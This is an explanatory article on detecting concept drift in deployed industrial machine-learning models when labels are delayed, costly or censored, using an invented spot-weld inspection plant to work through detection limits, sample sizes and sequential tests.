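# Concept Drift and Label Scarcity in Monitoring Industrial Machine-Learning Models

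## What changes after a model is deployed, and why are labels missing?

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a machine-learning model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts. In a factory or process plant, a new supplier, a worn tool or a changed recipe can cause drift, which often makes the model less accurate. Engineers build the model from past records that contain both the inputs and the true outcomes, then test and approve it. The deployed model is often static, meaning that its parameters stay fixed while the plant keeps changing. To check whether the model still works, someone has to compare its outputs with labels, which are the true outcomes for particular inputs, such as a laboratory assay or the result of cutting a part open. In industry, these labels are often late, expensive or unavailable.

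### Three industrial uses

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a hard-to-measure process quantity from easily measured ones. Plants use soft sensors for quality, concentration or yield, which their instruments often do not measure continuously. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) give the example of mineral thickening, where a tank separates water from ground ore and a soft sensor estimates how concentrated the slurry at the bottom is. This concentration affects how efficiently the plant removes water and how safely the waste, or tailings, can be stored. A biased estimate can affect control, alarms and production schedules, while new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days. Changing the parameters of a validated model also invalidates its certification.

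In visual inspection, a camera photographs each part and a model looks for defects. The common design, according to *SPARC* (2026), joins a frozen general-purpose image model to an anomaly detector fitted on pictures of normal parts. A change in lighting, viewpoint or object position is enough to make new pictures no longer match the training pictures. A missed defect raises costs later in production and can compromise safety. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) studies print defects on the chassis of electric shavers, where each category of defect indicates a different cause earlier in production. A model trained on few examples may classify an unfamiliar defect as a familiar type with high confidence, and engineers then look for the fault in the wrong place.

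Failure prediction estimates how long a machine will keep running, so that a workshop can repair it in time. Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026), in *SurvCF(t)*, work on vehicle fleets, where overestimating that time can leave a bus or truck broken down on the road, while underestimating it wastes usable parts. The period in which an alarm is useful can be short. Hamaide, Joassin and colleagues (2022), in *A two-level machine learning framework for predictive maintenance*, studied a condenser that spins at 7,500 revolutions per minute inside a particle accelerator, and they counted an alarm as correct only if it came within the 15 days before a failure.

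### An invented weld inspection

An invented car plant will serve as a running example. Its classifier predicts whether each of 10,000 spot welds a day is sound or defective, using the current and resistance that sensors record during welding. About 2% of the welds are defective, or 200 a day. Each day the plant cuts open 50 welds, chosen at random regardless of the classifier's predictions, and the results arrive three days later. The classifier's error rate was 1% when the plant approved it, or 100 wrong predictions a day. The engineers consider an error rate of 3% harmful.

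The numbers in the example above are invented, but manufacturers do face this problem. *Literal-Aware Knowledge Graph Embedding for Welding Quality Monitoring* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which uses data from the manufacturer Bosch, reports that a car body can have up to 6,000 weld spots. The traditional check destroys the body, so manufacturers use it on only a small sample. A spot that is too small joins the sheets badly and can endanger the people in the car.

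A model's risk is its expected loss on current data, which in this plant is its error rate. A harmful shift is drift that raises the risk above a tolerance fixed in advance, here 3%. The labelling budget is the number of labels the operator can obtain in a given period, here 50 a day. Label latency is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label. Here it is three days, during which the plant makes another 30,000 welds.

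A drift detector compares recent data with reference data and raises an alarm when they differ enough. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when no harmful shift has happened, and its detection delay is the time from the start of a harmful shift to the alarm. Engineers check a detector every day, and each check could raise a false alarm. A statistical guarantee is anytime-valid if it holds no matter how often they check. Many classifiers also report a confidence with each prediction. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct.

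An error rate is a crude measure when defects are rare. Passing every weld without inspection would give an error rate of only 2%, which is within the plant's tolerance, but it would let all 200 defective welds through. The split between missed defects and false rejections therefore matters. If half of the classifier's 100 daily errors are missed defects and half are rejected sound welds, it misses a quarter of the defective welds and rejects about 0.5% of the sound ones.

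### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Write X for the inputs and Y for the true outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Drift is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y. This distribution can be split into P(X), which describes which inputs occur and how often, and P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the input, which a predictive model is trained to estimate. It can also be split into P(Y), how common each outcome is, and P(X|Y), what the inputs look like for a given outcome.

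Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the weld plant wins an order for a vehicle with thicker sheets. Readings typical of thick sheets become more common, but a weld with a given reading is as likely to be defective as before. The classifier's overall error rate can still rise. If it errs on 0.5% of thin-sheet welds and 5.5% of thick-sheet welds, its overall error rate is 1% when thick sheets make up a tenth of production and 3% when they make up half.

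Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, dirt on the sheets may make defects more common, while defective welds still produce the same readings as before. Suppose a classifier misses a quarter of the defects and rejects 0.5% of the sound welds. If the share of defects goes from 2% to 10%, its error rate rises from about 1% to almost 3%, even though it treats each kind of weld as it did before. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, therefore monitor recall, the share of defective items that the model catches, and specificity, the share of sound items that it passes. Label shift leaves both unchanged, so a fall in either suggests a different cause.

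Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) gives an example from forging. A model estimates a forging machine's time to failure from the number and shape of the parts the machine makes. The plant then changes its raw material supplier, the metal's specification changes slightly, and the load on the machine increases. Making the same number of the same parts now wears the machine out sooner, but the model's inputs don't reflect the change because they don't include the metal's specification. Much concept drift occurs this way, when an unmeasured variable that used to be constant changes.

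The three definitions overlap, because label shift normally changes P(Y|X) as well, unless the inputs determine the outcome with certainty. *Stream-Based Active Learning for Process Monitoring* (2024), which studies spot welds on car bodies, associates a high resistance at the end of the weld with a poorly formed joint. Suppose such a reading is 20 times as common among defective welds as among sound ones. When 2% of all welds are defective, a weld with this reading has a 29% chance of being defective, so the best single guess is that it is sound. When 6% are defective, the chance rises to 56%, and the best guess is that the weld is defective. Label shift still deserves its own name, because the problem is much easier when P(X|Y) is known not to have changed. An engineer who learns the new share of defects can then calculate the new P(Y|X) from the old data.

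Papers define "concept drift" differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu et al., 2020) and *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen et al., 2021) use it for any change in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) also uses this wide sense, and reports the common practice of calling a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) keeps the term for a change in P(Y|X). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns models of students' learning, also requires that P(X) stay the same. Here, concept drift means a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also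 changes. The distinction matters because a method that detects drift in the wide sense may use only the inputs, and so can miss a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged.

Drift of any kind may also be harmless. If the weld plant installs better electrodes and fewer welds fail, the distribution has changed, but the classifier's error rate may well fall.

### How a change unfolds, and where

Jourdan and colleagues list the usual causes of drift in manufacturing, drawn from earlier literature. Tools and machines wear; materials, product variants and upstream processes change; operators differ in training and habits; temperature and humidity vary with the seasons; sensors fail, age or have a different zero point after recalibration. These causes develop very differently over time.

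Switching to a new supplier's steel causes sudden drift. Electrode wear causes incremental drift, which grows with every weld. Hinder and colleagues reserve "gradual" for a third pattern, in which old and new conditions alternate and the new ones slowly take over, as when a plant uses up old stock while new stock is coming in. Many other authors call any slow change gradual. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, for instance every humid summer, so an old model may be worth keeping.

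Drift can also be local, affecting only some of the inputs. Pyeon and colleagues give the example of a fault on one machine. Suppose the invented plant has 20 welding machines with equal output, and the classifier's error rate on one of them jumps from 1% to 21%. The error rate over the whole plant rises only to 2%, below the 3% that counts as harmful. The plant cuts open 50 welds each day, and only two or three of them come from the faulty machine.

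### A faulty sensor or a changed process

Suppose a thermometer in a furnace starts to read ten degrees high. The hardness of the steel still depends on the true temperature in the same way, but the soft sensor receives only the recorded temperature, and the relation between that and hardness has changed. The soft sensor's errors grow just as they would if the steel itself had changed.

The two cases call for different responses. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish concept drift from data corruption, in which an upstream fault alters the recorded inputs. Corruption doesn't change the relation that the model should learn, so adapting to it is, in their words, "an error rather than a repair". If engineers retrain a soft sensor on the false temperatures, its predictions will be wrong again once a technician replaces the thermometer. They also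 warn that a detector that uses only the error rate may be unable to distinguish corruption from concept drift.

Zong and colleagues are less strict. Their method leaves the model frozen and corrects its output, allowing for a fixed offset or proportional distortion in the sensors as well as changes in the feed or process speed. This seems sensible when nobody can reach the sensor until the next shutdown, provided the correction stops when the fault ends. Either way, someone first has to work out which kind of change has occurred, and maintenance logs may help more with that than the data stream does.

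Sensors often age while external conditions are also changing. Jourdan and colleagues tested common algorithms on a public dataset from an industrial test rig at the University of California San Diego. Over 36 months, 16 gas sensors recorded 13,910 runs, and the task was to identify which of six gases was present. The researchers trained each model on a random half of the data from the first ten months and tested it on the remaining 26 months. Accuracy fell strongly for every algorithm. Because the sensors and external conditions both changed during this period, the experiment shows that static models decay but not how much of the decay came from the sensors.

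### Why labels are missing

Some labels are only delayed. A soft sensor gives its estimate immediately, but the laboratory result follows hours or days later. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) studies iron-ore sintering, where this also happens. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines latency as the label's arrival time minus the input's, and sets it to infinity if the label never arrives. It also notes that most research on partly labelled streams assumes that any labels that arrive do so immediately. But in the weld plant, as in many others, most labels never arrive and the rest are late.

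If every label arrives after the same delay, the operator's information is out of date but not otherwise distorted. A delay that depends on the outcome also biases the available labels. For example, when a model predicts whether a pump will fail within 30 days, a pump that fails on the second day can be labeled that day, but one that survives can't be labeled until the 30 days are over. Failures are therefore far too common among the labels received for recent predictions. Prati and de Faria tested a correction that fills in missing labels with the model's own calibrated probabilities, but it removed only part of the bias under this kind of delay.

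Other labels cost too much. Sensors on a welding line record a resistance curve for every weld at almost no cost, as *Stream-Based Active Learning for Process Monitoring* points out, but the ultrasonic test that checks the joint is slow and expensive. Cutting the joint open costs even more because it destroys the part. In other processes, labeling requires an expert's time or an experiment that interrupts production.

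Defects and failures are also rare, because plants and machines are designed to avoid them, so spending more on labels adds examples only slowly. Hamaide and colleagues had 39 complete histories of their condenser, from installation to replacement, and only 11 ended in a failure. Prati and de Faria use the formula (1 − p)^n for the probability that a random sample of n items contains no defective one when a share p of all items is defective. For the weld plant, with p = 0.02 and n = 50, this is 36%. On more than a third of days, the plant cuts open 50 welds, finds no defect, and gets no information about how many defects the classifier misses.

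Real defects also tend to come in bursts, which makes the stretches without defects longer. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, a class that made up about 8% of all items was absent from 58% of windows of 60 items. The formula, which assumes that items are independent, predicts less than 1%.

The last kind of missing label is the most awkward because the model's own prediction leads to it. A label is censored when it can no longer be observed because someone acted on the prediction. If a model warns that a pump will fail, and the crew replaces the bearings and the pump keeps running, nobody can know whether it would have failed without the repair. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with lifetimes, uses "censored" more broadly. As Karazian and colleagues explain, the term there also covers machines that were still running when the recording stopped.

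When a crew overhauls every machine that a model flags, the failure log can't show whether the alarms were correct. Suppose a model flags ten of 100 pumps and the crew overhauls those ten. If the model is perfect, the ten would all have failed within the month and the other 90 would not, so the overhauls prevent every failure and the log shows ten alarms and no failures. The log is the same if the model is worthless and all 100 pumps were healthy. An operator who counts every alarm without a failure as false will conclude that all ten of the perfect model's alarms were false. An operator who excludes the flagged pumps because their outcome is unknown will find no errors in the worthless model. The only failures still visible are those of unflagged pumps, and a model can keep these down simply by flagging more pumps.

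Published evaluations have to choose a convention for counting alarms, and the choice affects the score. Hamaide and colleagues count any alarm on a preventively replaced machine as false, and 28 of their 39 histories ended in preventive replacement. Some of those machines may have been close to failure, in which case the alarms were right and the score is too low. The same assumption affects the training data, where these histories are treated as healthy throughout. *Predictive maintenance on event logs* (2020), which studies a fleet of cash machines, discards every alert after the first, because in the field the first alert would have brought a technician whose work changes the machine's later behaviour.

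The same problem arises in medicine. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers hospitals where clinicians give preventive treatment to patients whom a model rates as high-risk. The untreated patients, whose outcomes can still be used to check the model, are then mostly those it rated low-risk. Monitoring that ignores this can produce too many false alarms about the model. The paper also uses simulations to examine how too much trust in the model can delay the discovery that its performance has declined. This might happen for the same reason as with the pumps, where a crew that acts on more alarms leaves fewer outcomes to check.

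Choosing a sample independently of the model's predictions avoids this circularity. Prati and de Faria show that labels from a random audit represent the whole stream, so an error rate computed from them is unbiased, though noisy. Where the model's decisions determine which labels arrive, they require at least some random audits of the items that would otherwise go unlabelled, because a correction for those items can't be validated without them. For pumps, this would mean leaving a few flagged machines alone to see whether they break, which few plants would accept. A plant could examine the old bearings for wear instead, but wear is a different outcome from pump failure. The weld plant doesn't have to make this compromise, because it chooses its 50 welds regardless of the classifier's output. If it cut open only rejected welds, it could measure how many good welds it was scrapping but not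 how many defective ones it was shipping.

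## Can a loss of accuracy be detected without any labels?

Some losses of accuracy cannot be detected without labels, however much other data a plant collects. A monitor that used only the sensor readings and the classifier's outputs would let the weld plant avoid destructive tests and the wait for their results. Such monitors exist and detect many changes in the inputs. However, a short proof shows that none of them can detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged.

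### Two worlds with the same data

A label-free monitor receives the inputs X and whatever the model computes from them, such as predictions and confidences. Because the model is static, its outputs depend only on the inputs and add no new information about the true outcomes. Any alarm rule is therefore a function of the inputs, perhaps combined with random numbers.

Imagine two worlds in which the inputs have the same distribution. In the first, P(Y|X) is the same as when the plant approved the model, and the risk is acceptable. In the second, P(Y|X) has changed and the risk is too high. The monitor's data have the same distribution in both worlds, so an alarm is equally likely in both:

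P(alarm | harmful shift) = P(alarm | no harmful shift)

The left-hand side is the monitor's power, the probability of an alarm when a harmful shift has happened, and the right-hand side is the false-alarm rate. If the engineers set the false-alarm rate at 5%, the monitor will detect this shift 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random at the same rate. A larger sample doesn't help, because the two sides are equal at any sample size. Checking every day doesn't help either, because an alarm on any given day is as likely in the second world as a false alarm is in the first.

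Unlabelled data also put no upper limit on the risk. If every outcome were reversed, a classifier with a 1% error rate would have a 99% error rate on the same inputs.

In the weld plant, the classifier rejects about 200 welds a day, of which 150 are defective and 50 are sound. It passes the other 9,800, including 50 defective ones. Suppose a new batch of steel cracks inside after welding, but the current and resistance during welding are the same as before. Each day, 200 more of the welds it passes are now defective. Its wrong predictions rise from 100 to 300 a day, its error rate from 1% to 3%, and the share of defective welds among those it passes from about 0.5% to 2.6%. But the classifier still rejects 200 welds a day with the same confidence as before, and every chart of its inputs and outputs looks normal.

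The same reasoning applies to out-of-distribution detection, which flags items unlike the training data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers a detector that adapts its threshold as data arrive. If more items have unusual scores, either ordinary items have drifted or outliers have arrived that resemble unusual ordinary items, and the detector can't tell which without labels. The paper derives an upper limit on the share of an ideal detector's power that a label-free method can guarantee while keeping its guarantee on false positives. The limit is α/(π + α(1 − π)), where α is the false-positive rate and π is the share of outliers. For α = 5% and π = 10%, that is about 34%.

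Monitors that reduce each item to a single score miss even more, because different data can produce the same scores. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) studies a family of tests that accumulate evidence of change from such scores. He replaced images of handwritten digits with images of letters, sampled to have the same score distribution, and the test could not detect the change. In an example in *Conformal Blindness* (2026), a drastic change also raised no alarm, even though the score was based on knowledge of the true distribution.

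### Inputs can change while accuracy holds

Inputs can also change without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the weld plant switches to a vehicle whose sheets have a different coating, so that every resistance reading shifts, but the classifier still makes errors on 1% of welds. An input monitor would correctly report a large change, but the engineers would find the predictions no less accurate than before.

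*A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) constructs artificial data in which all the points move but the existing classifier's error stays the same, so detectors that track the error raise no alarm. A retrained classifier could do better on the new data, so an alarm from a detector that monitors the inputs may be worth investigating even when accuracy hasn't fallen.

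*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites 2022 work by Eck and colleagues on deployed supply-chain models. Eck and colleagues compared old and new data with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure how far apart two distributions are. Every test was highly significant, but none of the differences mattered in operation. With enough data, such a test will detect differences too small to affect anything.

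### Concept drift is hard to identify even with labels

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023), ask which kinds of drift a detector could recognise on any data stream. They call a detector universal if, given enough data, it is more likely to raise an alarm on any stream with drift than on any stream without it. Universal detectors exist for changes in P(X), and for changes in the joint distribution P(X, Y) when labels are available. None exists for changes in P(Y|X), even if every item has a label.

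The difference comes from the statistical test each task requires. Detecting a change in P(X) means testing whether the inputs depend on time, and good tests for this exist. Detecting a change in P(Y|X) means testing whether the outcomes depend on time once the inputs are known. Hinder and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Shah and Peters that no test can do this with useful power without assumptions about the data. The rough reason is that no two welds have exactly the same readings, so a small difference in readings could always explain a difference in outcomes.

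Labels are still useful, because an operator doesn't have to identify the kind of drift. The weld plant can find out whether the classifier's error rate has reached 3% by labeling a random sample of current welds and counting the errors. The result may not show what changed. Hinder and colleagues prove that a model's loss can change without concept drift, as when the plant starts to weld more thick sheets. Concept drift can also leave the loss unchanged, for example if technicians repair one welding machine on the day another starts to fail.

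The experiments used streams of six blocks with 250 items each. Concept drift occurred once, between the third and fourth blocks, and four other changes affected only the inputs. Each detector received a score from 0 to 1 for how well its alarms matched the concept drift. Detectors that used labels scored from 0 to 0.99, depending on the method and dataset, and many raised frequent false alarms. An unsupervised detector called ShapeDD scored between 0.29 and 0.49. It raised an alarm at the concept drift in 66% to 100% of runs, but it also responded to at least half of the changes that affected only the inputs.

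Hinder and colleagues conclude that unsupervised detectors could find possible change points, which a second test would then check for concept drift. But in these experiments the inputs changed at the same moment as P(Y|X), so ShapeDD's success doesn't show that it could detect a change in P(Y|X) alone. In the weld plant, an input alarm might prompt the engineers to cut open more welds, but the cracked steel would never trigger that alarm.

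### Demonstrations on loans and a simulated survey

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on 1.37 million Lending Club loans issued between 2008 and 2018. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans predicted defaults, and four monitors tracked its inputs, scores, confidence and predictive uncertainty. Solozobov made two versions of the data with the same noise added to three inputs, and in one of them also flipped 2% to 20% of the outcomes between default and repayment. Every monitoring metric was identical in the two versions in all ten yearly windows. When Solozobov flipped 3% to 25% of the outcomes without changing the inputs, every metric exactly matched its value on the original data.

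These results were guaranteed because none of the monitors uses the outcomes, so Solozobov presents them as a check that no label information had leaked into the monitors. The original data, with no artificial change, are more informative about monitoring in practice. The combined alarm was at "critical" from 2011 onwards because borrowers and lending standards had changed so much since 2008. By 2013, it had reached its maximum, with or without flipped outcomes. A monitor that compares each year with 2008 can therefore be on permanent alert and still give no sign of a further loss of accuracy.

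In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) used a survey about mental health in technology companies. They fitted equations for how each answer depends on others, creating a simulation, or "digital twin", that could generate new respondents. A classifier predicted who had sought treatment, relying heavily on whether people said their mental health interfered with their work. The researchers then weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps, by up to 50%, as if more people had started to treat themselves.

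The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. One monitor, which measured how well the inputs could be reconstructed from a compressed version, never raised an alarm. Another compared the distribution of each of the 22 inputs with the reference data and raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 measurements, including one where precision was 0.80. Lafrance and colleagues attribute these alarms to sampling noise, which is plausible because treatment influences no other variable in the simulation, so the change couldn't have affected the inputs. Even the true share of respondents who sought treatment differed significantly from the reference at only one measurement. Knowing how common an outcome is may therefore not be enough to detect a loss of accuracy, and an operator may need to match individual outcomes to predictions.

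Detection in the simulation also depended on how promptly labels arrived. An alarm set to go off when precision fell by more than five points first did so at step 6 with immediate labels and at step 10 with labels a week late. With labels a month late, it had not gone off by the end of the simulation, about five weeks after the drift began.

### Which assumptions make detection possible?

A label-free method needs an assumption that rules out one of the two worlds. One option is to assume pure covariate shift with overlap, meaning that P(Y|X) has stayed the same and every kind of input seen now also appears in the old labelled data. An engineer can then weight the old error rates for thin and thick sheets by the new production mix, as in the earlier example. The engineer can check for overlap using the unlabelled data, although this gets harder as the number of inputs grows. These data can't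 show whether P(Y|X) has stayed the same. For the cracked steel, the calculation would give an error rate of 1%.

Under pure label shift, the classifier still catches 75% of defective welds and rejects 0.5% of sound ones, but the share p of defective welds may change. The share q of welds that it rejects is then

q = 0.75p + 0.005(1 − p)

so p = (q − 0.005)/0.745. If rejections rise from 2% to 8% of all welds, about 10% must be defective, and the error rate follows from that. The assumption is partly checkable, because the new readings should be a mixture of the old readings for sound and defective welds. If they aren't, the assumption is false. If they are, it could still be false, as with the cracked steel. There, the classifier continues to reject 2% of welds, so the formula gives a defect rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%.

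A weaker assumption is that concept drift always comes with some change in the inputs. In *Time to Retrain?*, a study carried out partly at the telecoms company Ericsson, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) observe that many methods described as concept-drift detectors depend on this assumption, and that it isn't guaranteed to hold. Even when it does hold, an input alarm doesn't show whether the change has reduced accuracy. An operator could get useful evidence about the assumption by checking whether the inputs changed with each past loss of accuracy. But if the plant discovered those losses through input alarms, its records would be missing any losses that occurred without a change in the inputs.

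### Do physical causes leave traces in the sensors?

People who favour label-free monitoring can reply that two worlds with exactly the same inputs are a mathematical construction. Changes in a plant have physical causes, which usually affect something a sensor measures. For example, a worn electrode changes the resistance curve, and steel that cracks after welding may well conduct electricity slightly differently. Hinder and colleagues' survey of drift in unlabelled data similarly describes how a degrading sensor can alter all subsequent measurements.

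The reply is persuasive, and it is a practical reason to monitor more variables than the model uses, because each added sensor leaves fewer changes that could happen without showing up in the data. The forging model described earlier had no input for the metal's specification, but a load sensor on the machine might have revealed the change of supplier.

Still, a trace has to stand out from harmless variation, which can be large, as in the loan data. Automatic control can also remove the trace. Suppose the furnace's controller relies on the faulty thermometer from the earlier example, which reads ten degrees high. The controller reduces the heat until the reading returns to its target. The recorded temperature then looks normal, but the steel is ten degrees too cool and its hardness changes.

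The best-known evidence on how often P(Y|X) changes in practice comes from outside industry. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied US census data and traffic records. They trained models on one population, tested them on another, and split each loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in P(X) and a part due to changes in P(Y|X), by comparing the two populations on the kinds of input that both contained. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs, and changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of them, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. When an income model trained on data from California was tested on data from Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and 89% of that loss was due to changes in P(Y|X).

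Most of these comparisons are between places, whereas a plant usually monitors one process over time. In the study's comparison over time, a model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and only 13% of that loss was due to a change in P(Y|X). This is a single case, and a change of supplier may be more like a move to a new place than like seven years passing. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised 2025) is an enlarged version of the study that covers eight datasets and 172 pairs of populations. Changes in P(Y|X) were again the most common kind of shift.

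These figures are stronger evidence against assuming pure covariate shift than against the claim about traces. California and Puerto Rico also differ in their inputs, so an input monitor would probably have raised an alarm, but it couldn't have determined the loss of accuracy from the inputs alone. Testing the claim about traces would require counting how often P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays nearly the same, which neither version of the study reports.

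Liu and colleagues suggest that P(Y|X) changes so often in tabular data because important variables are missing. They expect fewer such changes in image tasks, where the picture usually contains most of what determines the label. That seems right for a scratch on a shaver's chassis, but a crack inside a weld may not show up in a photograph of the surface, just as it doesn't in the resistance curve.

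## How many labels, and how much time, does it take to see that errors have risen?

Labelling a random sample of welds will eventually reveal any lasting rise in errors, even one caused by cracked steel that changes no sensor reading. The delay depends mainly on how many welds the plant can label. With 50 labels a day, the plant needs about eight days to notice that its classifier's error rate has risen from 1% to 3%, and it may need months to learn much about missed defects.

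### The arithmetic for the welds

Suppose the engineers label n random welds and calculate the share that the classifier got wrong. If the true error rate is still p₀ = 1%, this share varies around 1% with a standard deviation of √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). An alarm line 1.645 standard deviations above 1% gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The engineers also want an 80% chance of an alarm if the true rate is p₁ = 3%. For that, the line must lie 0.842 standard deviations below 3%, this time using the standard deviation for p₁. Both conditions hold when

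n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

which comes to about (0.307/0.02)², or 236 labels. Cutting open that many welds takes five days, and the last results arrive three days later. By then the plant has made about 80,000 more welds, and the classifier has got 2,400 of them wrong instead of 800.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when errors are this rare. An exact calculation for the 250 welds of five full days sets the alarm at six or more errors. This rule has a false-alarm rate of 4% and detects a 3% error rate 76% of the time. Both calculations assume that the five days begin when the error rate rises. If it rises in the middle of a five-day block, the count includes days from before the rise, and the alarm may not sound until the next block.

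Smaller changes take far longer to detect, because n grows with the inverse square of the difference. The earlier fault on one of 20 welding machines raised the plant's error rate only to 2%, so detecting it takes about 790 labels, or 16 days of cutting. A larger budget of 500 labels a day would let the plant collect its 236 labels in half a day, but it would still wait three days for the results.

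Missed defects are harder to study because only about one of the 50 welds is defective. Suppose the plant installs a new classifier and wants to show that it misses fewer than 5% of defective welds. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of no misses among n labelled defects would be 0.95^n, which falls below 5% at n = 59. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event's rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Setting 3/n to 5% gives 60 defects, which would take about two months to collect.

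Even a good classifier would often fail this test. If it misses 2% of defects, it has only a 30% chance of catching all 60, and a single miss raises the requirement to 93 defects, or three months. Large changes in the miss rate are easier to detect. The existing classifier misses a quarter of the defects, and by the first formula it would take about 21 labelled defects, or three weeks, to notice that this rate had doubled.

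### Detectors that follow the error rate

A sample-size formula describes one test, but engineers want a rule they can apply every day. Lu and colleagues describe several that follow the model's errors as labels arrive. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate over all labels since a fixed starting point. When the rate reaches a warning level, DDM starts training a new model, and at a higher level the new model replaces the old one. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and raises an alarm if the window can be split into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than a threshold. Because ADWIN checks every split, the user doesn't have to decide in advance how many labels count as recent.

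An EWMA chart, or exponentially weighted moving average, gives recent labels more weight. Its value Z changes with each label:

Zₜ = (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁ + λeₜ

where eₜ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The chart raises an alarm when Z exceeds its usual level by a set number of standard deviations. According to Lu and colleagues, the recommended λ for one such detector is 0.2. This is far too high for the weld plant, because a single error would lift Z from 0.01 to about 0.21. An ordinary control chart has its limit at three standard deviations, here about 0.11, so every error would raise an alarm, and a healthy classifier makes one in the sample every other day. The plant would need a much smaller λ, which averages over more welds but reacts more slowly.

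A CUSUM, or cumulative sum, chart adds up evidence for a particular change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give it in a multiplicative form:

Mₙ = (probability of result n after the change / probability before it) × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

For a change from 1% to 3%, each error multiplies the score M by 3 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, so it takes 54 correct predictions to cancel one error. The chart raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold. The maximum in the formula keeps the starting point for each update from falling below 1. Without it, a long run of correct predictions would delay the alarm when errors later rose.

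Most of these rules detect a statistically significant change, whether or not it is harmful. An increase in the error rate from 0.2% to 0.6% could trigger DDM even if the plant can accept both rates, and ADWIN also responds when the error rate falls.

### Why daily tests raise too many false alarms

If the engineers repeat the 5% test each morning on all the labels collected so far, the risk of a false alarm grows with each test. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulates this effect for trials that compare two equally good treatments. Testing the accumulating data once at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time, but the figure rises to 14% with five tests, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. It approaches 100% as the tests continue. Testing each day's labels separately raises the risk even faster because the results are independent. Over 20 days, the chance of at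 least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate the problem with simulated data. They calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound that should exceed the true average only 10% of the time. It met that standard when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it exceeded the true average at least once soon passed 10%.

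One fix is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests, for example by giving test i a share proportional to 1/i². This is valid but stricter than necessary, because tests on mostly the same data tend to produce the same false alarms. In the simulations, bounds corrected this way were looser than a bound designed for continuous checking.

Repeated checking also inflates the rate of false claims that a model is safe. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) studies how to certify that an update to a language model rarely changes decisions it wasn't meant to change. Rechecking an ordinary upper bound after every five samples gave a false certificate 33% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

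### A test that allows continuous checking

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence bounds, recalculated as data arrive, that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. This makes it anytime-valid. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, explain the underlying idea as a betting game. The engineers start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet against the claim that the error rate is at most τ. Each label multiplies their stake by

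1 + λ(z − τ)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and λ is the size of the bet, which they choose before seeing the label. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes the stake grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 5%, a stake of 20 is therefore good evidence against the claim, no matter how often anyone has looked.

In the weld plant, τ is 3%. If the true error rate is 6%, the best λ is about 1.03, and each error then doubles the stake while each correct prediction shrinks it by 3%. The engineers can get a lower bound on the error rate by running one such bet against every possible rate. The bound is the smallest rate whose stake hasn't yet reached 1/δ.

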